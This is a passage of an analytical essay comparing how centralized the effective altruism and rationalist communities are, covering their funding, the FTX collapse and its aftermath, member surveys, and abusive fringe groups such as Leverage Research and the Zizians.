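Open Philanthropy also funded some of the alternatives to it. In 2022 it supplied 83.5% of the money for the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to EA groups and similar projects. An organizer whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could apply there and get a decision from different people, but if Open Philanthropy had stopped giving, both sources of funding would have shrunk.

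Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is still the largest funder of this kind of work, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026). Its annual budget for careers and effective giving has risen from about $10 million to about $30 million. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the previous year's figure. That is about a fifth of the roughly $1 billion it gave to all causes.

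New donors make Coefficient Giving less dependent on Good Ventures, but they don't add independent judgment if the same staff choose the grants. Jack Lewars, who writes about EA funding, worries that when one funder with one outlook controls most of the money, a single philosophical or methodological error can spread through the whole system, a concern that *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* discusses. Donors who hired their own advisers would do more to reduce that risk. Moore thinks a coming wave of newly wealthy donors could bring the largest expansion of funding yet, but is unsure when the money will arrive or how the donors will spend it.

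The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) wants EA Funds, which includes the Infrastructure Fund, to raise more from other donors. MacAskill cited the separation of EA Funds from CEA as a success in 2023, but the two merged again in 2025. If CEA's plan works, EA will have a stronger second source of money, but it will belong to CEA, which already runs EA's main conferences and forum.

### MacAskill's case for moving in each direction

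MacAskill saw several reasons to centralize EA further. One dishonest person can damage everyone who uses the name, so it helps if somebody has the job of dealing with such people. Charities also lack the prices that businesses use to learn which services people want. And without coordination, a bad project may go ahead because of the unilateralist's curse. If nine of the ten people who could start a risky project think it harmful, the tenth can still start it, and the most optimistic person is often mistaken.

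He also thought it was easier to decentralize a movement than to centralize one, so staying fairly centralized would keep more options open. He gave the most weight to this argument and the one about handling bad actors. CEA's slow departure from Effective Ventures suggests that decentralizing can be hard too.

On the other side, MacAskill feared that the mistakes of EA's early thinkers would become doctrine, and he thought competition produced better organizations. Above all, he doubted that anyone could centralize EA much further. A central body could refuse people money or ban them from conferences and the Forum, but it could not stop them from calling their work effective altruism. Those penalties would also be harsh for someone who merely disagreed with a strategic plan.

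He leaned towards decentralization, though he was very unsure. He wanted EA to resemble an academic field more than a club, and his favorite comparison was analytic philosophy. The American Philosophical Association runs large conferences, but individual philosophers founded the field's best-known job board and its main ranking of graduate programmes because they thought people needed them. He suggested that somebody similarly start an EA journal, a guide to the movement's organizations and a group to watch for major risks to EA.

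EA has since become less centralized in some ways and more centralized in others. MacAskill guessed that around half of the projects in Effective Ventures would leave, and all of them except CEA did. He also wrote that no organization saw itself as responsible for EA as a whole, but that changed when CEA took up stewardship. He had said he would be interested to see a new head of CEA try to centralize some things, if they could earn the legitimacy to do it.

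### Does a dominant funder make a movement centralized?

Michael Plant, a philosopher who directs the charity evaluator Happier Lives Institute, replied that MacAskill's own description showed EA to be very centralized, because one organization had most of the money, another controlled the central structures, and the senior people all came from those two. Plant gave EA about 8 out of 10 for centralization and the environmental and feminist movements 2 or 3, though he called that comparison a "hot take". He accepted that nobody was legally in charge but thought a very small group was in charge in practice.

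Another commenter, Michael_PJ, objected that Plant was treating money as the only thing that mattered. EA contains many small organizations that make their own plans. Open Philanthropy could in theory have threatened to defund any of them over any decision, but it did not behave that way. Michael_PJ saw EA as "a pretty decentralized movement that currently happens to have a dominant funder".

This is a good description of how most decisions get made, but a funder can influence people without threatening them. In a later Forum discussion, one member expected that if they worked at CEA, they would be extremely careful not to upset its main funder, and that this would affect what they thought as well as what they said. Such caution leaves no record, so the absence of threats is weak evidence that the staff feel free.

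EA Norway got most of its money from a CEA grant, but between 2018 and 2021 its board protected the group by raising the executive director's salary from private donors. The board had agreed to return what was left of the grant if it ever found CEA's conditions unacceptable, and this plan was credible because the separate salary meant the group would still have one employee. The board never returned the money, but it argued openly with CEA and got some changes.

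EA Berlin had no such fallback. In 2023 it was hiring a community manager when it learned that CEA would not fund the position. A former organizer said CEA had withdrawn money it had promised. CEA's staff replied that they had never guaranteed the money and thought it might do more good in a country with less support. The group cancelled the position, and volunteers carried on without a manager.

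Plant is therefore closer to the truth about jobs and large projects, while Michael_PJ is closer about everything people can do in their spare time. A funder that supplies 70% of the money can largely determine how professional EA is, but it has much less control over whether people in Berlin meet.

### The same test for the rationalists

The rationalists also have volunteers who need almost nobody's permission and paid institutions that depend on a few people. Lightcone Infrastructure runs both their main website, LessWrong, and their main venue, Lighthaven. It reports more than 35 programmes and large events at Lighthaven in a single year, with many thousands of attendees. Even the volunteer meetups depend on Lightcone to some extent. In *Meetups Everywhere 2025*, Screwtape and Alexander (2025) thank the LessWrong team as well as the coordinator, Skyler, for making that autumn's meetups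 happen.

In this respect the rationalists are more centralized than EA, where different organizations handle career advice, donation pledges and the main forum.

The two communities also share funders. CEARCH treats Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports MIRI, CFAR and Lightcone, as one of the three core funders of EA's movement building and related work. Those three supplied 82% of the money CEARCH counted. Tallinn also gave $699,000 to the EA Infrastructure Fund between 2017 and 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1 million in 2016. The overlap is smaller now that Coefficient Giving no longer recommends grants to Lightcone.

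In the table, "high" means that one or two people or organizations hold most of the power in question. The scores are rough judgments, and those for agenda are the least certain.

| | Effective altruism | Rationalist community |
|---|---|---|
| Money | High: one funder supplies about 70% of the money for movement building | High for the main organizations, which share a large donor; low for meetups, which need very little money |
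| Authority | Low: boards control their own organizations, but nobody controls the movement | Low: founders have great power inside their organizations and little outside them |
| Agenda | Medium: CEA and large funders favor some causes, but members can choose others | Medium: Yudkowsky and Alexander are very influential, but readers vote on what others write |
| Entry | Medium: anyone can join, but CEA decides who attends EA Global | Low: any reader can attend an ACX meetup, though LessWrong's moderators reject some posts |

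The two communities differ most clearly in how people join them. EA also has many more paid organizers, so its local groups depend more on a few funders. Neither difference is large enough to make one community centralized and the other not.

One commenter thought averaging such scores was misleading because the highest score matters most, especially if it concerns money. An organization that controls the grants can direct a movement without a membership list. MacAskill agreed that decision-making power was the most important part of centralization, but replied that the parts limit each other. A funder that can't expel people or stop them from using the movement's name has less power than one would expect from its budget. The commenter's rule works well for paid staff, who can lose their jobs, but poorly for volunteers.

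### A membership that elects CEA's leaders

Plant proposed turning CEA into a society whose members pay a fee and elect its trustees, as the American Philosophical Association does. People who had attended an EA conference or taken the Giving What We Can pledge could get their first year free. He reasoned that the harder a service is to avoid, the more its users should control it. Members would therefore have a say over the main conferences, the Forum and the introductory material, but not over charities and grantmakers, because there is room for many of those.

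Letting members elect CEA's trustees would resolve the complaint that CEA claims to look after a community that has no say in who runs CEA. A member who disliked the balance of causes on EffectiveAltruism.org could vote for different trustees, and CEA could truthfully say that it spoke for its members. EA Norway's members already elect its board and can pass resolutions that the board has to consider. They also elect representatives whom anyone can approach with a problem.

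The best objection is that members could not pay for what they would control. EA Norway's fees roughly covered the cost of its annual meeting. James Herbert of EA Netherlands liked the idea of national associations jointly running much of what CEA does. He pointed to a society in Newcastle whose roughly 1,000 members each pay £150 a year. If 10,000 effective altruists paid that much, they would raise £1.5 million (about $2 million), less than a tenth of what CEA spent in 2025. Large donors would have to supply the rest and could stop if they disliked what members voted for.

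Plant answered that members' societies accept large donations all the time, and that their leaders only have to justify the terms to the members. Elected trustees could at least publish those terms and refuse bad ones. But members would have more control over something they could afford to fund themselves. Several people suggested the Forum, which could probably run on a smaller budget.

Others worried that the most enthusiastic and sociable members would vote for things they enjoyed, while the poor, animals and future generations had no vote. Herbert replied that unelected leaders can be self-interested too, and members have no way to remove them. Another commenter expected elections to centralize EA further, because CEA would have a stronger claim to lead it. Michael_PJ asked whether CEA's lack of legitimacy was a problem at all. That lack was easier to overlook in 2023, before CEA claimed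 a wider role in the movement.

### Giving up a single global community

An essay posted on the EA Forum after FTX collapsed asked instead whether EA should be a community at all. Its author had been a graduate student at the research institute RAND, where people left wallets on their desks. That trust was safe because the campus had security cameras and somebody checked time sheets closely enough to question a student who had billed for two 16-hour days in one week. EA had been just as trusting without the checks. The author thought that trust without checks could work only in a small group, and that EA would have to either build the checks, with the bureaucracy they require, or stop expecting strangers to trust each other just because they share an ideal.

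The author preferred to stop. People would still read the books, hold meetups and give to charity, but "being an EA" would not be an identity. Campus recruitment would end, and conferences for particular causes or careers would replace EA Global. Local groups would fund themselves, ideally with money that members had not already pledged to charity, because the author considered a pleasant social life a personal expense.

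With these changes, a scandal at one charity would do less damage to people who had never worked there, and nobody would need to manage the whole movement's reputation. Berlin's organizers would not have to wait for CEA to approve a salary, and people could no longer count spending on their own friends as altruism.

The best objection came from a reader who lived far from any large EA group. Close social ties strongly predict whether people stay involved in a cause, and everyone this reader knew who worked full-time for an EA organization credited EA Global with getting them more deeply involved. The reader also thought unpaid organizers couldn't do as much without outside money and guidance. The author replied that friendships don't require a global community and that groups in places like London and the San Francisco Bay Area could pay for their own events. The London group probably could,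 but that doesn't help someone in a city with only a few effective altruists.

ACX meetups show that people can keep meeting without recruiters or salaries, but a meetup doesn't have to produce biosecurity researchers or persuade anyone to give away a tenth of their income. Single-cause conferences would probably serve people who have already chosen a cause about as well as EA Global does, but they would be worse for a student who wants to do good and hasn't decided how.

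## What the FTX collapse did to each community

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. More than $8 billion of customers' money had disappeared, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. He was an effective altruist and one of the movement's largest donors. He had also given money to rationalist organizations, so the collapse tested both communities, though not equally. Effective Ventures, which housed CEA and around a dozen other projects, had received $26.8 million from FTX and its foundation that year. Lightcone Infrastructure had received about $4 million in all.

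### Bankman-Fried's rise within effective altruism

Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT when he met William MacAskill in 2013. MacAskill persuaded him that he could do the most good by taking a well-paid job in finance and giving the money away, which effective altruists call earning to give. In 2017 Bankman-Fried started a trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA. They planned to donate half of the profits to EA causes.

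TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) reports that Alameda's first money came from two EA donors. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, the rationalists' most important patron, lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether.

Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019 and added a charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, in 2022. In less than nine months the fund gave more than $160 million to EA causes, including $13.9 million to CEA. The philosopher Nick Beckstead ran the fund, and MacAskill advised it without pay. Both were also trustees of Effective Ventures, so they had roles at the donor and at one of its main recipients. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report by the regulator for England and Wales, says this made it unclear which organization they were acting for at any given time. The regulator found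 no evidence that either man had acted against the charity's interests.

MacAskill also lent Bankman-Fried his reputation. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

### The warnings of 2018 and 2019

By then, MacAskill had heard serious complaints about Bankman-Fried. At a meeting in April 2018, Mac Aulay and other managers at Alameda offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned. In a document they prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and lying for his own gain. He refused, and four managers and about half of the firm's 30 employees left.

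Four people told TIME that Mac Aulay and others took their concerns about Bankman-Fried to MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. They said he lied, avoided ordinary business controls and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. MacAskill heard such warnings from at least three people in 2018 and 2019. One person wrote in an email at the time that MacAskill had dismissed their worries as "rumor". Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer and a close friend of Mac Aulay, recalled that MacAskill treated the matter as one person's word against another's. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions because Effective Ventures had commissioned an investigation, and Karnofsky did not respond.

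None of the people who gave these warnings predicted a huge fraud or said they had reported a specific crime. Prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, after the walkout. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, a former Alameda employee points out that staff who left before FTX existed could not have had first-hand knowledge of how it later treated customers' money. These facts are a good defense against the charge that EA's leaders should have foreseen the theft, but a much weaker defense of vouching for Bankman-Fried, since a charity doesn't need proof of a crime to stop presenting a donor as an example.

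EA therefore did fairly well at the first stage of detection. People noticed the problem more than four years before the collapse and told leaders who could have acted. But most of the movement never heard about it. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* appeared only after FTX failed. Bankman-Fried left CEA's board in 2019, and CEA did not tell TIME why. Organizations that applied to the Future Fund three years later had no easy way to learn that half the staff of his first company had quit.

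Concentrated influence made this worse. Another early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in EA and his closeness to MacAskill discouraged people who wanted to work at EA organizations from criticizing him. But those who did speak up knew whom to approach, whereas rationalists would have had no comparable group of leaders to tell. There is little sign that rationalists judged Bankman-Fried better, and Lightcone also took his money.

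Neither community could have prevented the fraud, because nobody in either had authority over FTX. EA's leaders could have given Bankman-Fried less prestige and planned for the loss of his money. That would have reduced the harm to EA, but it might have done little for FTX's customers.

### What Effective Ventures did

Effective Ventures was badly prepared for a crisis. Its projects had a combined budget of more than $100 million, but neither the British charity nor its American sister had a chief executive, and volunteer boards made the main decisions. Robinson took over the American charity in January 2023, a year before he moved to CEA. He writes in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that when FTX collapsed, the only in-house lawyer had been there for a few months and covered only British operations. He calls it embarrassing that some projects had spent money that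 FTX's foundation had promised but never paid, which meant they were using funds that nobody had committed to them.

The British trustees acted quickly after FTX failed. They reported the matter to the Charity Commission eight days after the bankruptcy, barred MacAskill and Beckstead from decisions about it, and set aside the FTX money they still held, £3.3 million and $300,000. The Charity Commission opened an inquiry in December 2022 and concluded in May 2024 that the trustees had been diligent. It was more critical of the charity's conduct before the collapse, when the charity had not followed its own financial policies or reviewed them regularly as its income grew. The charity had begun asking new trustees to disclose conflicts of interest only in October 2022, a month before FTX failed.

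Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to find out what its staff and trustees had known. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Legal fees for the investigation and related work came to more than $750,000. Effective Ventures published the conclusion but not the details, to protect confidential sources and its legal privileges.

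The investigation's published conclusion covers only whether anyone knew about the crime, so it doesn't answer TIME's question about the warnings. MacAskill and Beckstead had cited the investigation as their reason for not discussing those warnings. Someone could have handled them badly without knowing about the crime.

Robinson opposes a further investigation. He argues that anyone with new information would probably share it only in confidence, so an investigator could not publish enough to restore trust. He also thinks skeptics would distrust an investigator from inside EA, while an outsider might misunderstand the community. These are good reasons to doubt that one report could settle everything, but leaders could still write down which warnings they received and what they did next without an investigator. Many people have since published their recollections, and Robinson collected links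 to them.

Both charities settled with the FTX estate, which was recovering money for creditors. *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* gives the total as $26,786,503, equal to everything they received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The money came either from FTX originally or from donors who had agreed to this use. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the American charity's share of about $22.5 million. Someone replying to his post promised that new donations would not go toward the settlement.

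Every trustee on both boards has since left. Some could do little because they could not take part in business involving FTX, and others were burned out or disagreed with the board and with EA's leaders. In choosing replacements, the charities put more weight on experience running organizations and less on philosophy. They also began checking the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000 and keeping a list of people whose money they would refuse.

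Robinson doubts that these checks would have exposed FTX. Effective Ventures' tool relies mainly on existing legal investigations and reports of misconduct, so it may miss anyone the authorities haven't caught. He thinks only an expert financial audit could have uncovered the fraud. Effective Ventures now also gives more weight to judgments of a donor's character, which may be a more useful change because its leaders had that kind of evidence in 2018.

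### How one legal entity spread the damage

After the collapse, Effective Ventures required staff and trustees to get approval for any public statement about FTX. Its lawyers feared that the FTX estate would use careless remarks in court. MacAskill tried several times to publish something, but the lawyers strongly advised against it. In February 2023 Effective Ventures narrowed the rule to comments on its relationship with FTX and its own legal structure, but some staff remained afraid to speak.

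The rule was so strict partly because all the projects shared legal risk. CEA might have wanted to explain itself to effective altruists, but another project with no interest in doing so could have lost money if the explanation led to a lawsuit. Robinson thinks the rule seriously damaged the community's attempts to understand what had happened and reduced trust in its leaders. He is still unsure whether it was a mistake, because it may have prevented undeserved lawsuits.

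Effective Ventures' structure therefore spread some of the damage, by exposing projects to claims over grants that other projects had received and by silencing people who might have helped others understand the scandal. But Effective Ventures also negotiated on behalf of many projects at once, found the money to repay the estate and hired lawyers whom a small charity could hardly have afforded. Robinson and the boards decided to break it up. Their reasons included that the risks of sharing a structure now outweighed the benefits, in their view, and that most of the projects wanted to leave.

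Separating organizations is a good way to keep one's legal problems from spreading to the others. It protects their reputations less, because a newspaper reader who associates EA with fraud won't check which charity signed the grant agreement. FTX had used EA's language in its own advertisements, so effective altruists with no connection to Effective Ventures also had to answer for Bankman-Fried.

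### Lightcone's dispute with the estate

Lightcone had far less money to fall back on. It had used its FTX grants mainly for shared offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for AI safety researchers. Habryka said it had spent almost all the money by the time FTX collapsed. It ran out of cash in early 2023 and stayed in the red until around the third quarter. He asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to return to FTX's creditors, but Open Philanthropy refused.

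Habryka offered the estate about $700,000, which he described as a large fraction of Lightcone's assets and cash. He said the estate rejected this without a counter-offer and then took the matter to court. The two sides eventually settled.

One critic on the EA Forum had expected Habryka to settle or repay the money earlier, since he had been particularly vocal about EA's part in the harm. The criticism has some force, because BERI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, returned all its FTX funds. According to the *FTX examiner report*, the estate also collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing them. But Lightcone could not easily return money it had already spent, and if it had emptied its accounts, it might have had to close LessWrong. Effective Ventures could repay everything because it had donors willing to help.

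Lightcone also had a problem similar to that of Effective Ventures. It was still part of CFAR, so FTX had paid Lightcone's grants to CFAR, and a dispute over them could threaten CFAR's workshops. The legal damage didn't spread to MIRI, which was a separate charity, or to ACX meetups, which had almost nothing a creditor could claim. EA groups outside Effective Ventures were protected in the same way. How far the legal damage could spread depended on which organizations had shared a charity, a mistake both communities had made.

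The FTX estate is now unlikely to bring new claims against grantees. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* notes that the estate had until November 2024 to file them, unless a grantee had agreed to extend the deadline.

The rationalists had less of a public reputation to lose. They had no organization that promised to protect it, and Bankman-Fried had publicly presented himself as an effective altruist. This helped them avoid much of the blame, but it is little evidence that they had chosen their donors more carefully.

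### What the surveys found

Only EA has detailed data on how its members reacted. Rethink Priorities, working with CEA, surveyed 1,312 people about FTX in December 2022. Among respondents, 31% said they had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leaders other than FTX and Alameda employees. While 58% said the crisis had given them concerns about organizations such as CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, only 25% had new concerns about EA's principles. Most still trusted the three organizations, though distrust was highest for CEA. Nearly half (47%) thought the community had responded well so far, and 21% disagreed.

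The answers might have been worse a few months later, since TIME did not publish its investigation until March 2023. Another survey, from December 2023 to January 2024, found lower satisfaction than in the weeks after the collapse.

| Survey | Mean satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Main survey, 2020 | 7.26 |
| Main survey, 2022, including answers from before and after the collapse | 7.16 |
| Answers from late 2022, after the collapse | 6.99 |
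| Follow-up survey, December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 |
| Main survey, 2024 | 7.11 |

The main surveys suggest a small decline in satisfaction between 2020 and 2024 that was not statistically significant. The lower figure from the December 2023 follow-up survey may reflect a real slump followed by a recovery. But only 398 people took that survey, and most of them heard about it through emails to earlier respondents or a post on the EA Forum. Those who came by email were more satisfied than the rest, so the way people heard about the survey affected the result.

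In the follow-up survey, 41% of respondents agreed that EA had a "vacuum of leadership" and 22% disagreed. The silence that Effective Ventures had imposed may have contributed to this view, though respondents were not asked why they held it. And 46% wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, while 26% did not. Among the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 13% named FTX as a very important one, compared with 20% for leadership in general and 22% for the way EA chooses between causes.

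People who left EA are mostly missing from all of these figures. Someone who stops reading the Forum and unsubscribes from newsletters is unlikely to see the survey and has little reason to fill it in. Their absence can make a community look healthier than it is. Suppose 100 members have an average satisfaction of 7.2, and the 20 unhappiest, who all answered 4, leave. The average rises to 8, although nobody has become happier.

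New members' scores can also hide departures. In the 2024 survey, people who had joined that year gave an average score of 7.55, compared with 6.25 among those who joined before 2010. The overall average could therefore stay steady even if newcomers replaced many of the people who knew Bankman-Fried's history. The results may also be biased in the other direction, since angry people are sometimes more eager to respond. Rethink Priorities acknowledged both possibilities, but its data can't show which effect is larger.

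Other answers point to quieter forms of withdrawal. Among people still engaged enough to respond to the follow-up survey, 31% said they had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. 39% said they had become less involved over the past year, compared with 29% who had become more involved.

No published LessWrong survey seems to have tracked satisfaction or trust in leaders over the same period, so EA's losses are easier to see. The lack of such data on rationalists doesn't mean they lost less.

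### Damaged brand or lost trust?

In the strategy Robinson published in 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism treated FTX largely as a problem of reputation and said EA had been in "a defensive crouch" for more than two years. Better communication was part of the remedy, and Robinson hoped renewed growth would show funders, members and the public that EA had recovered.

Harri Besceli, who wants CEA to put EA's principles before growth, replied that EA had played a part in the FTX affair as well as being harmed by it, since its leaders had supported Bankman-Fried and held him up as an example. He argues that if people had good reason to lose trust, EA should become more trustworthy. Effective altruists rely heavily on each other's judgment, since nobody can check every charity and research question alone. He would therefore put governance, openness and accountability ahead of publicity.

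The surveys support Besceli's account of what happened inside EA. Many more respondents worried about institutions than about principles, and the most engaged people trusted CEA less, although they knew it best. They won't learn from a better website or more press coverage why the warnings had so little effect.

Robinson's explanation fits the general public better. Surveys showed that few people knew much about EA, and someone who has only heard of it through FTX may just need more information. Robinson has also addressed trust, in a long account of Effective Ventures that described its failures in detail and that Besceli praised. The two differ mainly over which should come first, and Besceli has the better case. EA grew fastest in 2022, partly thanks to FTX's money and Bankman-Fried's fame, when its trust in its biggest new donor was least deserved. Faster growth now is therefore poor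 evidence that the problem has gone.

Recovery looks better by the Centre for Effective Altruism's other measures. Early in 2026 CEA reported that morale was significantly higher than in 2023 and 2024, although it based this on anecdotes. One job candidate had avoided putting EA on her résumé until she read an April Fools' post by a CEA employee that mocked people who call themselves "EA-adjacent". CEA cut its spending by $5.9 million, or 24%, in 2024, but most of its programmes shrank only modestly. EA had lost much of its money and confidence, but its institutions could keep working.

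By late 2026, critics of EA no longer focused mainly on FTX. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth and ruling as an oligarchy. American officials were attacking it over AI. A hostile article from 2026 is therefore weak evidence that EA has failed to recover from FTX.

### Would either community catch the next one?

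Manifund hired Caroline Ellison in September 2026, and CEA refused to promote Manifund at events, which showed that CEA can now act quickly and publicly against an EA organization. *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* (Toon, 2026) quotes Robinson as writing that Ellison "hasn't done the work" to regain the community's trust. Austin Chen, who had run Manifund alone until he hired her, admitted that the decision might destroy Manifund. *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026) reports that Manifund also had a dispute with FTX.

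This case was easy to detect because Ellison's crimes were public and Manifund itself had announced the appointment. CEA also had no donation to lose. A better test would be a generous donor whom only a few former colleagues had complained about, and only in private.

Rationalists were discussing similar gaps two months later. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, worried that large, loosely supervised grants were coming back. In regranting, a funder gives selected people a budget and lets them choose who receives it. The Future Fund had kept its regrantors' names private so that others would not try to please them, but Young had heard that friends of some regrantors tried to anyway. Chen replied that he respected the reasons for secrecy but doubted it had worked, and added that Manifund names its regrantors.

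Young thought Open Philanthropy should have set money aside to investigate both Bankman-Fried and its own main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. This would have been awkward, since few organizations pay people to investigate their own funders. He also wanted somewhere for rationalists and AI safety researchers to report problems, and Chen proposed an "AI safety court" that would publish its verdicts and reasoning. EA at least has CEA's Community Health team, though people in both communities disagree about how well it has worked.

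Young invited investigative journalists to apply to Lightcone Commons, a new source of grants. He also asked whether funders would listen to findings they didn't want to hear. Bankman-Fried's colleagues had investigated him in 2018 without a grant, and two of the people they warned later took roles at his foundation.

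## Abusive groups and the power to exclude people

The people who warned effective altruism's leaders about Sam Bankman-Fried knew whom to warn, but someone mistreated by housemates or an employer may have no such person to go to. If they tell the host of a local meetup, the host can only exclude the offender from that meetup. Any further action depends on other people hearing the story, believing it and having some power to act on it.

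In August 2025 Brennan published a study of troubled groups at the edges of the rationalist community, based on interviews with ten people who had links to them. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless, and calls the bad ones "dysfunctional" to avoid arguing over what counts as a cult. The interviewees included exes, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend, and they probably spoke more frankly than they would have to a stranger. But ten people from one social circle can't show how common such groups are. One interviewee suspected that rationalists were no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only more interesting to read about, and the study doesn't rule that out.

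### Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians

Leverage Research was an independent organization whose staff wanted a single theory of the human mind. Their first attempt was called Connection Theory. Staff charted how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together, and practised "belief reporting", in which they resolved to tell the truth and then said what they really believed. People took the results literally, so someone who was briefly irritated with their partner might report not loving them and end the relationship.

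When the theory proved incomplete, Leverage's researchers tried bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. In many of Leverage's research groups, even deciding whose turn it was to get groceries came to involve somebody's beliefs about magic. Leverage finally split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

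Former insiders told Brennan that no single person was to blame. A trainer might break a colleague down in a six-hour session and then lie awake with panic attacks caused by sessions she had been through herself. Other research groups stayed fairly normal to the end, and those with practical goals, such as developing a cryptocurrency, tended to do better.

Leverage also had ties to effective altruism, even though EA had a professional body, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Leverage organized the early EA Summits that CEA later took over, and people close to Leverage ran a 2016 fellowship that CEA now counts among its mistakes.

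Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, an annual festival in the Nevada desert. Its leader, Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist, drew some of its ideas from a roleplaying game called *Mage: The Ascension*. He taught that people do everything for hidden selfish reasons, and he had a cynical explanation for every choice an outsider made. One member thought this cynicism did more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust anyone again. Another member, who had been stuck in a dead-end job for years, discovered that he could manage a dozen people when Dill put him in charge of building the camp. He wanted Brennan to know that the camp had not been all bad.

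The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists around Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz. News reports link them to six violent deaths. Brennan could not interview former members because there don't seem to be any.

### Vulnerable recruits and dangerous ideas

Most members of the dysfunctional groups were in a precarious position when they joined. Many were mentally ill, traumatized, unemployed or barely able to pay rent in the San Francisco Bay Area. Transgender people, whose families often cut them off, were especially likely to join. People with nowhere else to go are easier to mistreat and find it harder to leave. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of such groups, told Brennan that two people can have opposite experiences of the same group, largely because one felt secure enough to push back.

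Vulnerability can't be the whole explanation. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and he believed as fervently as anyone that the future depended on him. His housemates helped him act on that belief by learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities.

Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the main problem in their groups, whereas scholars of abusive groups often treat beliefs as excuses for a leader's control over followers. Rationalists admire people who "take ideas seriously" by noticing what a belief implies and acting on it, and people with "agency", who pursue their goals even when that means breaking rules. Someone with both traits and a mistaken theory can do a lot of damage.

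In decision theory, the study of how to make rational choices, the Zizians took the unusual position that a person should always escalate when threatened. If everybody knows that someone will fight back whatever the consequences, threatening them is pointless, so they may never have to fight. But the rule deters only people who know about it, and a landlord who wants to evict a tenant or an officer making a traffic stop probably doesn't.

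Brennan concedes that any account of the Zizians is speculative, then says without qualification that they turned violent because of this theory. The best evidence for the claim is the case of Maximilian Snyder, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the group's former landlord. Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she had little chance to control him in person. But he had not stood trial when Brennan wrote the study, and Brennan treats several of the group's alleged crimes as established.

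Brennan's interviewees also worried about consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its results are good enough. Dill persuaded some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he was no longer depressed, so almost any sacrifice to help him seemed worthwhile. Fear of AI can have the same effect on a larger scale. Someone who expects human extinction but can't get a job preventing it may join any project that seems to offer a way to help. One interviewee thought such high stakes also made people lose their sense of proportion, so that a gunfight with the police could feel about as important as an argument over the dishes.

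None of this depends on whether a community has a central organization. EA has plenty of consequentialists and people frightened of AI, and it recruits among students, who are often lonely. Before FTX collapsed, many effective altruists took their leaders' word for Bankman-Fried's character, so Brennan seems too generous in thinking that deference in EA leads only to poorly thought-out opinions about charities.

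### How the groups organized themselves

Leverage's researchers lived together, which saved money, and mostly made friends and dated within the organization. Leverage handled their meals, transport and mail. The researchers also held long "debugging" sessions in which they tried to fix each other's minds, and when a session set off a mental health crisis, Leverage looked after the person. This support was kind, but a researcher who left could lose a job, a home, a therapist and most of their friends at once.

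Secrecy made the problem worse because Leverage's research groups hid their work from each other, so the healthier groups didn't know enough to object to what the others were doing. Managers also disliked firing people, so they moved researchers to another group if they were harming others or being harmed by the techniques.

At Black Lotus, Dill controlled what people heard more simply. If a follower objected to his behavior, Dill asked several others for their opinion. Three might tell him he was wrong, but he would send a fourth, who agreed with him, to talk to the objector, who then thought everyone sided with Dill.

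Brennan also asked people how they had spent their days. Members of the dysfunctional groups recalled talking constantly about psychology and each other, including tense ten-hour conversations about what it meant to eat the last chip. People from Benton House had learned to drive, found programming jobs and started a novel. Brennan's argument implies that programmers soon find out when their code doesn't run, while a theory about a housemate's hidden motives can be wrong for years before anyone notices.

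A central steward could do a little about this by publishing advice like Brennan's, such as keeping work, housing and therapy separate, and by refusing grants or conference places to an employer that ignored the advice. But CEA has no more power to inspect a Burning Man camp than an ACX host does.

Disapproval from the wider community may have made Leverage worse. At rationalist parties its staff had to justify or apologize for their employer, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with people who might have helped them. Brennan therefore urges friends of people in such groups to stay in contact and not make them defend the group. So a community that wants to protect people should bar an abuser from its events but keep inviting the abuser's followers, which is hard when the followers are loyal.

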